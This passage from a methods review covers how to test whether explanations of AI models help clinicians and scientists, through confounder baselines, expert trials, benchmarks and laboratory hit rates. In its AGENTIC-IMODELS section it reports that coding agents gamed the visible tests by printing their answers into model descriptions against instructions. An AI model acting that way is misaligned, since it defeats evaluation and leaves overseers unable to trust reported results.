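The easiest check is to train a simple baseline classifier on confounders alone: age, sex and everything the team knows about how the data was collected, such as the hospital, the machine, the date and how long each sample waited to be processed. If this classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.75 in the OPTIMA cohort, a marker with 0.78 is unimpressive. If it stays near 0.5, the recorded confounders can't explain the marker's performance, although unrecorded ones still might.

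Next, the team should repeat the training with different random seeds for every step that involves chance. For the Alzheimer's study, that means retraining the disease classifier and the SAE, then checking whether fragment length dominates each time. Retraining only the final logistic regression would not show whether the explanation was stable.

The team should also repeat the search for the marker on different subsets of the cohort. Two random lists of 11 features out of 2,478 would share only 0.05 features on average, so even a small overlap would be more than expected by chance. But neighbouring measures of fragment length are closely related, so the search might select the median in one subset and the mean in another. The team should therefore report how often each feature reappears and how often the same type of feature does. Running the whole search on shuffled diagnoses shows how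 good a marker can look in the training cohort by chance.

An external cohort is the most expensive check and the hardest to replace. Its samples should be collected differently from those in the training cohort, since the same shortcuts will still work at a second hospital that collects samples the same way. The team should fix the marker, its weights and its threshold before looking at the new data. They should report how many patients the marker misses as well as the AUROC, because a marker can have a good AUROC and still miss most patients at the chosen threshold. Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network still ranked X-rays with fluid in the lungs well at Stanford, with an AUROC of 0.83, but it detected fewer than 1% of them at the threshold set at the training hospital.

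## Testing with domain experts and with stand-ins for them

The direct way to measure whether explanations help experts is a trial in which some experts get them and others do the same work without them. Checking that a result is correct doesn't measure this, because a disease marker can replicate in a new cohort even if the explanations played no part in finding it, and a heat map can outline the right lesion without changing the radiologist's decision.

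### A trial with four arms

Suppose biologists have to decide whether each of 50 proteins carries out a certain reaction in living cells. Laboratory tests have already settled the answers, but the biologists haven't seen them. The organisers randomly assign each biologist to one of four groups. The first group uses only sequence searches and the literature. The other three also get a model's predictions, with either no explanations, real explanations or uninformative ones. An uninformative explanation looks real but contains no information about the protein, for instance because the organisers took it from another protein or shuffled its scores.

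This control is needed because a coloured map may make people look longer, or trust the model more, whatever it shows.

The results below are invented. The model is right about 80% of the proteins.

| Arm | Correct when the model is right | Correct when the model is wrong | Correct overall | Minutes per protein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists alone | 72% | 62% | 70% | 6 |
| With predictions | 90% | 40% | 80% | 4 |
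| With predictions and explanations | 94% | 34% | 82% | 5 |
| With predictions and uninformative explanations | 93% | 33% | 81% | 5 |

Biologists with predictions and explanations did 12 percentage points better than biologists alone. Predictions without explanations account for 10 of those points, so the explanations' share of the gain is

(82 − 80) / (82 − 70) = 1/6

Even this is an overestimate, because the uninformative explanations also raised accuracy by one point. The content of the real explanations therefore accounts for only one of the 12 points.

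The explanations helped when the model was right and did harm when it was wrong. If p is the share of predictions that are right, the effect of the explanations in percentage points is

4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6

This is +2 for a model that is right 80% of the time, zero at 60%, and negative below that. Models are often less accurate on unfamiliar proteins, where biologists most want help, so the same explanations could be useful for routine proteins but harmful for unfamiliar ones.

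Overreliance means repeating a model's errors that the expert would have avoided alone. On the proteins the model got wrong, biologists working alone made the same mistake 38% of the time. This rose to 60% with predictions and 66% with explanations.

Accounting for time can also reverse the conclusion. At these speeds, biologists give 12 correct answers an hour with predictions alone and 9.8 with explanations. A database curator with thousands of proteins to label would do better without the explanations, but a laboratory about to spend a month on one protein would find the extra minute worthwhile.

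A trial also needs enough cases in which the model is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports that explanations improved accuracy, but all the advice in the study was correct, so anyone who copied it would have had a perfect score. In the invented trial, using only cases in which the model is right would have raised the apparent benefit of explanations from two points to four.

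*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021) has a better balance of correct and incorrect AI output, although it did not test explanations. Its 22 physicians each read 16 written cases, and half of them also saw an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses for each case. The list included the correct diagnosis in eight of the 16 cases. Organisers who include this many errors should weight the correct and incorrect cases by the model's real error rate when calculating overall accuracy. They should also expect some participants to notice the errors and trust the model less than they would in practice.

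Each participant should see the cases in a separately randomized order. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) cites research showing that people's trust in an automated system falls quickly after an error and is hard to restore, so one wrong prediction near the start could affect every later answer.

The main obstacle to testing with experts is the number of judgements needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 82%, a trial needs about 6,000 judgements per arm, such as 120 biologists judging 50 proteins each. It needs more if some biologists are much better than others, because one person's judgements aren't independent. Having each biologist work under several conditions, with different proteins in each, reduces the number needed considerably.

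### Trials with clinicians

Most published trials of this kind test medical decisions. The most informative one on wrong predictions is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). 457 American clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They first worked alone, then with a model's predictions. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-ray with the predictions.

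Some predictions came from a reasonably good model and others from deliberately biased ones. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had little to do with pneumonia, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

| Predictions | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
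| Biased models | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the 73% accuracy clinicians had when working alone. With the biased models, the heat maps recovered about two of the lost percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that heat maps give some protection, but it shows that they fall well short of restoring the lost accuracy.

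Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, compared two types of explanation. They asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read chest X-rays with advice the physicians were told came from an AI system. Local explanations marked the part of the X-ray the advice was based on, and global ones showed similar X-rays from other patients. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Physicians also spent less time considering the advice when the explanation was local. Because every physician got some explanation, the trial can't show whether either type is better than none.

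*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of these measured the effects of the AI's prediction and its explanation separately. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with a prediction, and finally with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the map was added. The last step accounted for only 0.8 of the 6.0 points gained, and the difference was not statistically significant. Practice may also explain part of the improvement, since the conditions came in a fixed order. Testing a second group that saw the prediction twice, without the map, would show how much.

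The results for skin cancer are somewhat more favourable. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that explains its diagnosis in the terms dermatologists use and shows where on the lesion each feature lies. In three phases, 116 clinicians diagnosed images without AI, with AI alone, and with AI plus explanations. The researchers measured accuracy, confidence and trust, and report significant gains over AI alone only in confidence and trust.

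*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), a later eye-tracking study of the same approach, did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, and the explanations raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over plain AI. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles diagnosed correctly. With 16 images, the gain is about half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. The result also depends heavily on which 16 images the researchers chose, and recruiting more dermatologists wouldn't reduce that dependence.

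The benefit can also depend on the user's experience. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that recommends insulin doses and explains its recommendations. Junior clinicians became significantly more accurate with it, while senior clinicians hardly changed. Averaging the two groups would have hidden this difference and suggested a modest benefit for everyone.

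These trials show that explanations sometimes improve accuracy by a few points, but that most of the improvement usually comes from the predictions themselves. The trials are weaker evidence about research, because a diagnosis takes minutes and often has a known answer, whereas a biologist's choice of experiment may take months to prove right or wrong. Similar trials with research scientists are much rarer.

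### Confidence and trust as outcomes

In He and colleagues' study, senior clinicians became more confident even though their accuracy barely changed. In a trial, that counts as a harm unless they had been underconfident before. Confidence is useful only when it is calibrated, meaning that people who say they are 80% sure are right about 80% of the time.

The Brier score is one way to measure calibration and accuracy together. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the person's stated probability of being right and y is 1 if they were right and 0 if not, so lower is better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, while someone who is 60% sure scores 0.16 when right and 0.36 when wrong. An explanation that makes everybody more certain therefore improves the score only if it also helps them recognize when they might be wrong.

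*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) looked for this pattern among people diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the prediction was right, participants' confidence rose on average by 0.296 with the prediction alone and by 0.409 with an explanation. When it was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.056 with the prediction alone and by 0.154 with an explanation. A good explanation should have this effect, but the standard errors were large, so the difference between the two conditions may be due to chance.

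Many studies measure only whether people like or trust the system. In Vancompernolle Vromman, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues (2026), *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, 1,252 lay users received an assessment of their well-being, and every type of explanation made them more satisfied than no explanation did. They might have been just as satisfied with a persuasive explanation of a wrong assessment.

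Explanations don't reliably increase clinicians' trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) reviewed seven studies of medical images and found a clear positive link between explanations and trust in four of them. Chanda and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.087) between clinicians' trust and how far the system's reasoning overlapped with their own.

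Trust is also a poor measure of whether people can find the model's mistakes. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists described using three kinds of explanation to judge how far a cancer had spread. They most trusted the kind that most resembled clinical reasoning. Another kind let them check individual lesions, which helped them find local errors but not errors in how the model used the lesions to assign a stage. A trial could measure error detection directly by planting both kinds of error and counting how many the radiologists catch.

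### A more realistic task can change the verdict

A test with real experts can still be unrealistic. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) revisited an experiment that had suggested some explanations helped professional analysts review online purchases for fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the general task but removed several simplifications. For example, they judged decisions by their financial consequences, since approving a large fraudulent order costs far more than approving a small one. They tested three popular explanation methods and found no evidence that any of them improved on what analysts achieved with only the data and the model's score.

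Trials in biology could easily make the same simplifications as those on fraud. A trial could use equal numbers of enzymes and non-enzymes even though real candidates are mostly non-enzymes, or it could forbid participants from running BLASTp. It could also count all errors equally even if one kind wastes a month of laboratory work and another has no consequences. Each choice might make an explanation look useful by removing information or incentives that biologists normally have.

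### Teaching an expert what a model knows

The trials so far test whether an explanation helps an expert with the case at hand. A scientist may care more about learning something that carries over to new cases. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested for this kind of learning with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

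They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts, which they represented as directions, much as an SAE does. They kept only concepts that were both new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it was poorly represented in a set of human games. It counted as teachable if training a weaker version of the network on example positions made that version choose AlphaZero's move more often in other positions involving the same concept.

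Four grandmasters then solved puzzles built around the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often on the new puzzles than on the first set. The researchers gave them no verbal description of the concepts, so any learning came from the examples.

The final puzzles were new, so the grandmasters could not have succeeded by memorising answers. But they might have improved through practice or by getting used to AlphaZero's style. With only four players and no control group, the study can't separate these effects from learning a concept. A larger study could include a control group, made up of half the players, that learns from AlphaZero's solutions to randomly chosen positions. If the concepts matter, the players who studied them should improve more than the control group on puzzles for those concepts,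 but not on other puzzles.

The design would suit biology well. Researchers could find an SAE feature for an unfamiliar protein motif, show biologists examples of it, and test them on proteins from families they had not studied. Grading would be harder than in chess, where AlphaZero plays well enough for its moves to be a reasonable answer key. In biology the answers would have to come from experiments, because a biologist who learned to agree with a model would also learn its mistakes, such as DeepECtransformer's error about YciO.

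### Ratings by experts

A much cheaper approach is to show experts the explanations and ask what they think of them. Wellawatte and Schwaller (2025), in *Human interpretable structure-property relationships in chemistry using explainable machine learning*, did this with XpertAI, a tool for chemists. XpertAI trains a model on a dataset of molecules, uses SHAP or LIME to find the most influential features, and has the language model GPT-4o search a set of papers and write an explanation of why those features matter.

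Five graduate students in chemistry compared XpertAI's text, an answer from ChatGPT and a SHAP plot for each of five problems, such as why some molecules dissolve better than others. They scored the explanations on accuracy, interpretability, accessibility, usefulness in research and specificity to the data, with up to six points for each. XpertAI had high average scores on every scale. The students often considered the SHAP plots useless for further research, although the plots contained the same feature rankings that XpertAI started from.

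This suggests that the students valued the written account, but GPT-4o can probably find a plausible reason for almost any feature. Wellawatte and Schwaller could test this by giving XpertAI the features in shuffled order of importance. If the students rated the resulting texts just as highly, their ratings would reflect the writing and the literature rather than the model being explained.

The study deliberately included a weak case, a dataset on the flammability of only 79 compounds, from which Wellawatte and Schwaller expected the model to learn false relationships. In this case, the students scored XpertAI below ChatGPT on everything except specificity, so raters can detect some poor explanations. But nobody used an explanation to design a molecule or choose an experiment, and the students rated "usefulness in research" by guessing how useful the explanations would be.

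Experts can also rate an explanation highly because it is obvious. In *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors*, Lella, Nabi and colleagues (2026) asked five medical professionals whether the risk factors their model identified made clinical sense in 300 randomly chosen cases. The experts agreed with about 82%, compared with 65% to 75% for three baselines. The model generally gave the most weight to blood glucose, followed by body mass index and age, which doctors already know are risk factors. Listing these three for every patient might score as well, so the study should have included that as a baseline.

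The baselines are also unclear. One table describes them as methods from earlier papers, while another attributes the same figures to logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting. The rating is labelled as agreement with attention scores, but none of those three methods produces attention scores. Lella and colleagues take the agreement as support for using the model in healthcare, but they didn't test whether doctors made better decisions with it.

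Experts rate an explanation by comparing it with what they already believe, so their ratings measure plausibility. They can't judge faithfulness because they can't see what the model computed, and they can judge biological correctness only where the biology is known. Chanda and colleagues describe how relying on prior beliefs can mislead a dermatologist. If a map highlights the lower left of a lesion and she finds a suspicious feature there, she will assume that the model used it, even though the map doesn't show why the area mattered.

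Researchers can also design explanations to be plausible. He and colleagues had doctors review explanations of their insulin model, then used the feedback to constrain the explanations to agree with medical knowledge. Three endocrinologists, who didn't know which version they were seeing, judged the constrained explanations more correct than the original ones. But if the model had relied on something medically absurd, the constraints might have hidden it from clinicians.

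### Scores for agreement with expert features

Computed scores let researchers test a method without asking experts to review each result. For *The FIX Benchmark*, Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2025) worked with specialists to define what experts look for in six datasets from medicine, cosmology and psychology. A surgeon, for instance, thinks about organs rather than the pixels a computer receives. The benchmark measures how closely the groups of pixels, words or time points that a method proposes match what the experts look for.

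For an input with d parts, such as pixels, the score is

FIXScore = (1/d) Σᵢ (average agreement of the groups that contain part i)

A part that no group contains scores zero. If experts have outlined features, a group's agreement is its highest Jaccard index with any outline. For the other datasets, a formula measures agreement. For maps of the universe, for example, it measures how purely a region consists of dense clusters or empty voids.

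Suppose an image has ten pixels and the surgeons have outlined one organ of four pixels. A method that proposes exactly those four gets (4 × 1)/10 = 0.4. A method that puts the whole image into one group has a Jaccard index of 4/10 for every pixel, so it also gets 0.4. With only one outlined feature, a perfect outline scores the same as no outline. If the surgeons had outlined a second organ of three pixels, two exact outlines would score 0.7 and the whole image would still score 0.4.

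This probably helps to explain some of the benchmark's results.

| Dataset | Whole input as one group | Random groups | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Maps of matter in the universe | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Changing light from stars and galaxies | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Politeness in online discussions | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
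| Emotion in online comments | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

For gallbladder surgery, no real method did as well as treating the whole image as one feature. On the maps of matter, random groups did almost as well as the best method. Jin and colleagues conclude that current methods agree poorly with experts, but on these two datasets a better method might not score higher. The results for chest X-rays, starlight and emotion are more informative because real methods clearly beat both baselines.

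The answer key also has a weakness for the X-rays. Jin and colleagues had no dataset with both diagnoses and anatomical outlines, so they used outlines drawn by another neural network. Several of the methods they tested also divide an image by colour or position without using the model that makes the prediction. A high score therefore means that a method's groups resemble the experts' concepts, even if the model doesn't use those concepts.

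Jin and colleagues describe their aim as application-grounded evaluation, but in Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms the FIX benchmark is functionally grounded, because no expert performs a task with the features. They report no trial showing that experts work better with features that score higher. None of the six datasets covers proteins or genomics, so a biologist would have to define new expert features before using FIX in either field.

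### Simulated users

Other stand-ins try to do the user's task. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained an algorithm on the information a user would see, including the explanation, and measured how well it answered the user's question, such as whether a model's training data contained a certain fault. The simulations identified the explanations that helped online workers in the team's experiments.

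The student network that Schut and colleagues used to filter chess concepts works in a similar way. So does the incremental-value test, which in effect simulates a user who can combine numbers perfectly. All of these methods are better for ruling out explanations than for confirming that they help. If an algorithm with plenty of training examples can't extract the answer from an explanation, the answer may well not be there, but a biologist might still overlook an answer that the algorithm can extract. Online workers are also a weak substitute for scientists, whose knowledge might make an explanation easier to use or unnecessary.

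### Language models as readers

Language models can read an explanation and answer questions about it, as some of the tests of SAE feature descriptions require. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, used them to test how easy a statistical model is to understand. They gave a language model only the printed description of a fitted model, such as

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

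and asked questions such as what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. There were 200 tests, covering the most important inputs, the effects of changing them and the input needed to reach a given output. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, then tried to invent new types of model that would predict accurately and pass more tests.

The agents had access to 43 of the tests, and Singh and colleagues held back the other 157. TabPFN, a neural network that was the most accurate standard model, passed 17% of the hidden tests. One of the new models, HingeEBM, was nearly as accurate and passed 71%. But some of the new models did much better on the 43 known tests than on the hidden ones. Several of these printed the answers to the known tests in their descriptions, although the researchers had told the agents not to.

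A subtler problem is that a model's display may not be faithful to how the model makes predictions. In eight of the ten models that Singh and colleagues examined closely, the agent had designed the display separately from the predictor. HingeEBM prints a simple slope for each input but predicts with a more complicated curve. A reader can answer more questions using the slope, but the answers may be wrong wherever the curve bends sharply.

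Singh and colleagues then tested whether the new models improved actual data analysis. Four AI agents each answered questions about 13 datasets, and GPT-4o compared their work with analyses by human experts. Access to the new models raised the agents' average scores by 8% to 73%, with the largest gain for the weakest agent. As a control, the researchers recommended existing interpretability packages to the agents in the same words. This made no significant difference for the weaker agents and raised the strongest one's score by about 3%, so the recommendation alone doesn't explain the results.

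This is better evidence of utility than most explanation methods have, but the users were AI agents. Agents are the right users to test if they take over much of the data analysis in a laboratory, as Singh and colleagues expect. For human scientists they are a stand-in, and the paper does not settle how well the tests reflect what people understand. Replacing the language model that answered the questions gave similar scores, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.85, but this does not show that people would answer similarly.

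In a small comparison with people, Wellawatte and Schwaller asked the language model Claude to choose blind between XpertAI's and ChatGPT's explanations. Claude chose XpertAI's for four problems and ChatGPT's for flammability, which broadly matched the students' ratings. But it gave XpertAI's many references as evidence of accuracy, and two of the ten references the researchers checked were wrong. Because the match is with ratings, it shows at most that Claude can imitate a judgement of plausibility.

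To show that a stand-in predicts how useful explanations are to experts, researchers would have to score several explanation methods with it, run the trial with experts on the same methods, and compare the two rankings. With only five methods, the rankings would have to be identical, or differ only by a swap of two adjacent methods, to make chance an unlikely explanation. Agreement that close would occur by chance about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders). The trial would also have to be large enough to rank the methods reliably, which is hard when they differ by only a point or two.

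## Counting confirmed discoveries and running the benchmark blind

The trials with experts used questions with known answers, but scientists mostly work on open questions. The strongest measure of help therefore compares how many hypotheses pass an experimental test when scientists choose them using explanations with how many pass when they use standard methods and spend the same money. Kendiukhov proposes much the same comparison under a fixed budget. This comparison depends on prospective validation, in which researchers commit to an experiment before anyone knows its result.

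### Hit rate, enrichment and cost

Three figures describe the outcome:

hit rate = confirmed hypotheses / tested hypotheses

enrichment = hit rate with explanations / hit rate with the comparison method

cost per confirmed finding = (cost of choosing + cost of testing) / confirmed hypotheses

In a hypothetical example, two teams look for stretches of DNA that raise a gene's expression, and each tests 430 candidates. The team with explanations confirms 43, a hit rate of 10%. The team with a standard method confirms 22, or about 5%, so the explanations give an enrichment of about 2. Producing and reading the explanations takes $20,000 of specialists' time, while the standard method costs $1,000. Whether the explanations are worth the extra $19,000 depends on the price of a test.

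| Price per test | Cost per confirmed finding, with explanations | Cost per confirmed finding, standard method |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $565 | $241 |
| $100 | $1,465 | $2,000 |
| $2,000 | $20,465 | $39,136 |

The two methods break even at about $44 per test. Below that price, the standard team does better by testing more. At $10 per test, the $24,300 that the other team spent would buy the standard team 2,330 tests and about 116 confirmed stretches, although its hit rate would probably fall as it worked down its list. A benchmark should therefore give both teams the same total budget, including the cost of the explanations. Results for equal numbers of tests are still worth reporting, because some laboratories have fewer samples than they could afford to test.

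### How many experiments the comparison needs

If the true hit rates are p₁ and p₂, each arm needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tests. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For hit rates of 10% and 5%,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

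per arm, or 860 in total.

| True hit rates | Tests per arm |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 80 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 26% and 24% | 7,300 |

The last row shows the hit rates from the earlier liver-cell example, with explanations and with the ranked list alone. Telling these rates apart would take 14,600 tests, nearly three quarters of all human protein-coding genes, so neither team could be very selective about which genes to test.

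Even with 430 tests per arm, the enrichment estimate is imprecise. If 43 stretches are confirmed in one arm and 22 in the other, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.2.

A pooled assay can easily handle 860 tests, because it puts thousands of DNA stretches or protein variants into one experiment and uses sequencing to measure the effect of each. But results from the same protein may not be independent. If a team tests 20 mutations in each protein, and results within a protein have a correlation of 0.1, the number of tests has to grow by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9, from 430 to about 1,250 per arm. Testing a few mutations in many proteins is better than testing thousands in one, which would show only that the explanations work for that protein.

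If purifying and testing one protein takes a biologist a month, 860 tests would take about 72 years of work. For assays this slow, the organisers could choose a problem with a high hit rate, where 80 tests per arm can be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. They can also test each candidate only once when both arms choose it. If each arm picks 100 candidates and 60 are on both lists, the laboratory needs 140 tests instead of 200, and only the 80 candidates on a single list can show a difference between the methods.

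*Critical assessment in the age of AI* (Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and suggests active learning, in which a program picks the experiments that existing models are least sure about. For explanations, this would mean testing the candidates on which the methods disagree most. Each experiment would then reveal more about which method is better, but the hit rates would apply only to those candidates.

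### Running the comparison blind

The organisers should first fix everything that someone could later adjust to improve a result. Each team deposits a dated list of candidates, an explanation for each one and a record of what the team spent. The organisers publish the assay, the confirmation threshold and the main comparison before the first test.

The lists should cover the whole range of explanation scores. If a laboratory tests only the 50 candidates with the highest scores and confirms 20, nobody knows whether low-scoring candidates would have been confirmed as often. Candidates with high explanation scores also tend to have high predictions, so the organisers should vary the two separately. The results below are invented and assume 400 tests.

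| | High explanation score | Low explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| **High prediction** | 30 of 100 confirmed | 28 of 100 confirmed |
| **Low prediction** | 6 of 100 confirmed | 5 of 100 confirmed |

A team that compared only the top left with the bottom right would report a sixfold enrichment, even though the explanation score makes almost no difference among candidates with similar predictions.

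The laboratory should also test negative controls, such as random candidates and candidates chosen with shuffled explanations. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies several interpretability methods to a model that builds molecules step by step, and finds atoms and motifs that match familiar chemistry. But its controls show that this match is not evidence that the model learned the chemistry during training. The paper leaves a controlled comparison of the attribution maps with random ones to future work. The laboratory also needs positive controls, because without them a broken assay looks like a series of wrong hypotheses.

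An independent person then mixes all the candidates, replaces their names with codes and randomises their order, so that the laboratory can't tell which method chose which candidate. This blinding matters most when the result involves judgement. *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a screen in which researchers scored colonies of mutant fungi by eye as smooth, intermediate or wrinkled. A researcher who knew which mutants a favoured method had picked might unintentionally score more of them as smooth.

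After unblinding, the organisers publish every result, including the failures. Failures can show which hypotheses are worth testing in the laboratory. When Jedryszek and Crook checked their feature descriptions against database annotations, claims about context held for 9 of 10 features that were active only in particular contexts, but for only 2 of 6 that also responded weakly to the same amino acid in many other places. A laboratory might therefore test the context-specific features first, though a pattern in 16 features could easily disappear in a larger set.

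### Matching the experiment to the claim

An experiment can confirm a weaker claim than the one in the explanation. Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026) review explainable AI for disease genetics in *From GWAS Signals to Molecular Mechanisms*. They want researchers to state whether an explanation identifies a statistical candidate, a molecule that carries the effect, or a mechanism with independent experimental support. Each of these needs different evidence.

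| Claim | Suitable experiment | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These letters of DNA raise gene expression | Reporter assay: attach the stretch, with and without the letters changed, to a gene whose product is easy to measure | Which gene the stretch controls in its natural place |
| This stretch controls a certain gene in liver cells | Edit the stretch in living liver cells and measure that gene's expression | Whether the gene affects the disease |
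| The reaction needs this residue | Mutagenesis: replace the residue and measure the protein's activity | Whether the mutant failed only because it folded badly |
| The protein does this job in the cell | Remove the protein that normally does the job and see whether this one keeps the cell alive | Whether it also does the job at its natural level |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. A reporter assay could show that a stretch of DNA is active, and a team might still name the wrong gene as its target. Ang and colleagues mention *FTO*, a gene with nearby disease-linked variants that turned out to act on distant genes. The last two rows are also easy to confuse, but a protein can meet one without the other, as YciO did when it passed a test in a tube and failed the one in the cell.

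A negative result may also reflect the conditions of the experiment. The fungal screen tested which genes *Candida albicans* needs to form a biofilm, a layer of cells that sticks to a surface. Databases already linked 34 of the tested genes to biofilms, but the screen confirmed only five. At least some of the others matter under different conditions, for example when the fungus is producing a mating pheromone. A benchmark should therefore use conditions that fit the claim and record a failure as "not confirmed under these conditions".

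### Antibiotics found through substructures

*Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, published online in *Nature* in December 2023, comes close to this design. Wong, Zheng and colleagues measured how 39,312 compounds affected the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and human cells. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and then predicted the antibiotic activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 compounds.

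An algorithm searched each compound with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity for a "rationale", a part of the molecule that the networks would score highly on its own. Compounds that shared a rationale formed a possible structural class. Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that active ones were more common in the classes derived from rationales. One class worked against MRSA, a drug-resistant form of the bacterium, and reduced skin and thigh infections in mice.

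The discovery is valuable, but the study doesn't isolate what the rationales contributed. The predictions had already narrowed millions of compounds to a short list. The rationales come from the same networks, so compounds with a rationale may just be the ones the networks predict best. The study had no arm in which chemists chose an equal number of compounds from the same list without seeing the rationales. Those chemists might have found the same class by grouping the high-scoring compounds by shared structure, which ordinary chemistry software can do.

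A follow-up could compare three groups of compounds with equal predicted scores: those in classes derived from rationales, those in classes found by ordinary grouping, and those in neither. It should count classes as well as compounds. Chemists can modify a whole class to make it safer or more potent, so one new class may be worth more than ten unrelated hits.

Researchers rarely test explanations in the laboratory on this scale. Zhou, Huang and Li found laboratory experiments in under 3% of the genomics papers they surveyed, and the marker from the Alzheimer's study has not yet been validated in larger cohorts.

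### Scoring explanations against later annotations

Organisers who can't afford to run experiments can score predictions against results that other researchers produce later. CAFA, the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation, has done this for protein function about every three years since 2010. *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods* gives the timetable of the second round. In September 2013, the organisers released 100,816 protein sequences from 27 species. Teams had until January 2014 to submit predicted functions, each with a score between 0 and 1. The organisers then waited until September 2014 and scored the teams on the proteins that had gained experimental annotations in the meantime.

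The delay makes the test stricter than one that hides known labels, such as the Nudix test described earlier. *Characterizing the state of the art*, which discusses the lessons of the first round, distinguishes true predictions from "blinded post-dictions", where the answer already exists and may have influenced how people built their methods.

The same delay could score explanations of protein models:

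1. The organisers freeze a copy of UniProtKB and choose proteins without experimentally supported active or binding sites.
2. For each protein, every team submits a predicted function and a score for each residue. It also deposits the model and the date of its training data.
3. The organisers add baselines, such as conservation scores, position in the chain and random scores.
4. They wait a year or more, then collect the active and binding sites that new experiments have established.
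5. For each protein, they measure how well each set of scores separates the new sites from the other residues, and compare every team with the baselines.

Wenzel, Grüner and Strodthoff (2023) set a precedent for the last step in *Insights Into the Inner Workings of Transformer Models for Protein Function Prediction*. They used integrated gradients to explain ProtBert, a protein language model with 420 million parameters. They correlated the scores for each protein's residues with its annotated sites, then tested whether the correlations were positive across the whole test set. When the model predicted the main class of an enzyme, the scores correlated significantly with active and binding sites in five of the six classes. When it predicted broader functions, the scores for "membrane" matched the stretches that cross the membrane, but the scores for "catalytic activity" and "binding" matched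 none of the annotations. All these annotations already existed, so a test that waited for new ones would be harder to pass.

A delayed test like this measures biological correctness. To measure utility, the organisers could add a track in which biologists propose functions for the same proteins, half of them with explanations and half with the predictions alone.

The main practical problem is getting enough confirmed answers. In the third round, CAFA3, only 377 proteins were available to compare molecular-function predictions across all three rounds. Experiments that identify individual residues are probably rarer, so a test of explanations might have to run for several years.

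### What new annotations leave out

New annotations also depend on what researchers choose to study. Schwartz and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 600,000 publications on about 20,000 human genes, which found that a few proteins had thousands of papers each and hundreds had none. An explanation that points to a popular gene is therefore more likely to be confirmed.

A correct proposal that nobody has tested yet counts as an error, just as motifs missing from Swiss-Prot do. *Gene Function Prediction from Functional Association Networks* warns that this penalises methods that find difficult functions, and that competitions may encourage tools that imitate experimenters instead of guiding them. Scoring the same submissions again several years later would help. The paper also used a different answer key, based on screens run after the prediction data was complete. These screens disabled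 genes across the whole genome, so they tested both obscure and well-known genes.

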